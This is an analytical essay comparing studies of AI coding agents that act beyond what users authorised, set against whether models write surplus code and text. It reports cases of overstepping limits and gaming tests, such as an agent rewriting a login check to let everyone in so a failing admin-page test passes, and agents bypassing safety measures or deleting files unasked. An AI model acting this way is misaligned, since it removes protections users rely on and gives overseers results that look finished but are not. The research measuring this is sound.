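Unlike padding, which always adds something, an out-of-scope action can save work. Qu and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make a failing test of an admin page pass. The agent rewrote the login check to let everyone in. The edit took only a few lines, but it was out of scope because it removed a protection.

Qu and colleagues sort their 500 scenarios into 24 categories. In a repeat of the main experiment, agents in Claude Code went out of scope in 37% of the scenarios that tempted them to bypass a safety measure. The 25 scenarios labelled "scope creep", the category closest to widening a task, produced no out-of-scope actions in three of the four harnesses and a rate of 9% in the other, Codex CLI. If out-of-scope actions came mainly from a preference for doing more, that category should have had one of the highest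 rates. However, the study uses fixed rules to identify violations, which can miss an extra change that nobody foresaw, and human reviewers accepted only 19 of 25 runs that the rules had flagged.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with many of the same researchers, gave agents long tasks with tempting shortcuts, each of which skipped steps but went beyond what the user had authorised. An agent biased towards extra steps should, if anything, be less likely to take these shortcuts. Taking one looks more like haste, which a reward for finished tasks could encourage without any preference for long text.

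*SNARE* reports that agents went out of scope in 19.5% of 10,000 runs across 20 combinations of harness and model. This is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the software steered runs towards the kinds of scenario that most often caused violations and added pressure to the tasks. Some prompts ended with a line such as "Feel free to clean up anything else", which comes close to authorising extra work.

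The count also includes runs in which the agent added or deleted a file without being asked, even if the user would have accepted the change. Violations of the scenarios' specific rules were much rarer, averaging between 1.6% and 6.5% at different stages of the runs the researchers plotted. Most of the 19.5% therefore seems to come from the rule about files. A new file nobody asked for is surplus output, so these file changes may have more in common with verbosity than the shortcuts do. But the overall rate doesn't separate additions from deletions.

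### Permission and the harness

If agents overstep because they misjudge what the user allows, telling them what is allowed should help. Qu and colleagues wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, differing only in whether they included a statement of what the user had consented to. In Claude Code, the model GLM-4.6 never went out of scope with the statement, but did so in 17.1% of scenarios without it. For Sonnet 4.6, removing the statement raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8%.

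The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied four other features. GLM-4.6 went out of scope in 14.4% of the scenarios that gave no boundary and 11.8% of those that stated one explicitly, a difference that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the variation in other features, but random variation doesn't by itself shrink an average effect. Stating the boundary may instead help mainly in scenarios like the 76 they selected by hand. In the larger set, an explicit boundary removed less than a fifth of the out-of-scope actions, so unclear permission can't be the whole explanation.

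The choice of harness made a larger difference. The table shows how often agents went out of scope in Qu and colleagues' 500 scenarios, with Sonnet 4.6's rate in *SNARE* for comparison:

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | Sonnet 4.6 in *SNARE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 12.8% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 13.5% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
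| OpenHands | 1.1% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 42.8% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate of the three models in Claude Code and the lowest in Codex CLI. The order of the models would stay the same if each had a fixed tendency to act that harnesses only scaled up or down. *SNARE* also found that particular combinations of harness and model accounted for 23% of the explained variation in its rates, compared with 56% for the harness alone and 21% for the model alone.

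The harness affected rates in both studies, but not in a consistent direction. OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study and the highest average in the second, where Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1% to 42.8%. The most likely reason is the rule about added and deleted files, which the first study did not use. If so, the high rates in OpenHands partly reflect how often its agents leave files behind, which is different from reading a colleague's password.

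Out-of-scope actions vary with permission and harness, but that is not strong evidence on its own against a habit like verbosity. The length of a model's text also varies with instructions, settings and the type of question, and models can still tend to write too much. A habit is what a model does by default, and the harness supplies much of what the model reads before it acts.

A selective response, in which a statement of consent removed the unauthorised actions but left the number of tool calls and the length of the closing message unchanged, would be more informative. The agent would then probably have misjudged its permission. If all three fell, the statement would have worked more like a general instruction to do less. Qu and colleagues logged the commands and tool calls in their paired runs, so someone could do most of this analysis without running the agents again.

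The amount of unneeded code depends much less on the harness. Goel and colleagues compared patches for tasks that the same model had solved in two harnesses. In GitHub's command-line agent, 91.0% of Claude Opus 5's code blocks were needed, compared with 90.3% in another GitHub coding agent. For three models that they also ran in Claude Code, the share changed by at most 1.6 percentage points. The amount of unneeded code therefore looks like a fairly stable trait of the model, as one would expect if it were the counterpart of wordy text. The rate of out-of-scope actions seems to depend more on the situation. However, the two comparisons are not equivalent, because Goel and colleagues examined only successful runs and did not use scenarios designed to elicit out-of-scope actions.

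### Wordy models and unneeded edits

None of these five studies measured how wordy the models it tested were. The nearest substitute is to compare Goel and colleagues' results with what developers say about their models' prose.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as wordy but careful about task boundaries. On SWE-bench Verified, only 28% of the blocks in its patches were needed to pass the tests, the second-lowest share among the 18 models. That share mostly depends on how many tests a model writes, and Astra's working code was about average, with 88.9% of blocks needed. On DeepSWE, however, where the tasks left room for surplus code, Astra left significantly more unneeded code than the average model did on the same tasks. Because Astra is also wordy, this result makes the evidence for carry-over slightly stronger than OpenAI's description would suggest.

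Claude Opus 5 and its successor point the other way. Anthropic's guides suggest that Opus 5.5 writes shorter replies, so carry-over predicts that its patches should contain less surplus:

| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Code blocks needed, SWE-bench Verified | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| Code blocks needed, DeepSWE | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| All blocks needed, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 45.1% |
| Lines of code changed, relative to the developers | 0.94 | 0.82 |

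Opus 5.5 changed fewer lines of code, but the unneeded share of its code hardly changed, and the fall in the third row suggests it wrote more tests. If its replies are shorter, that happened without a general reduction in unneeded edits. The models probably differ in many other ways, so comparing these two can't rule out carry-over. For a proper comparison, researchers could ask all 18 models a few hundred ordinary chat questions, count the words in their answers, and compare the counts with the patches Goel and colleagues have already graded.
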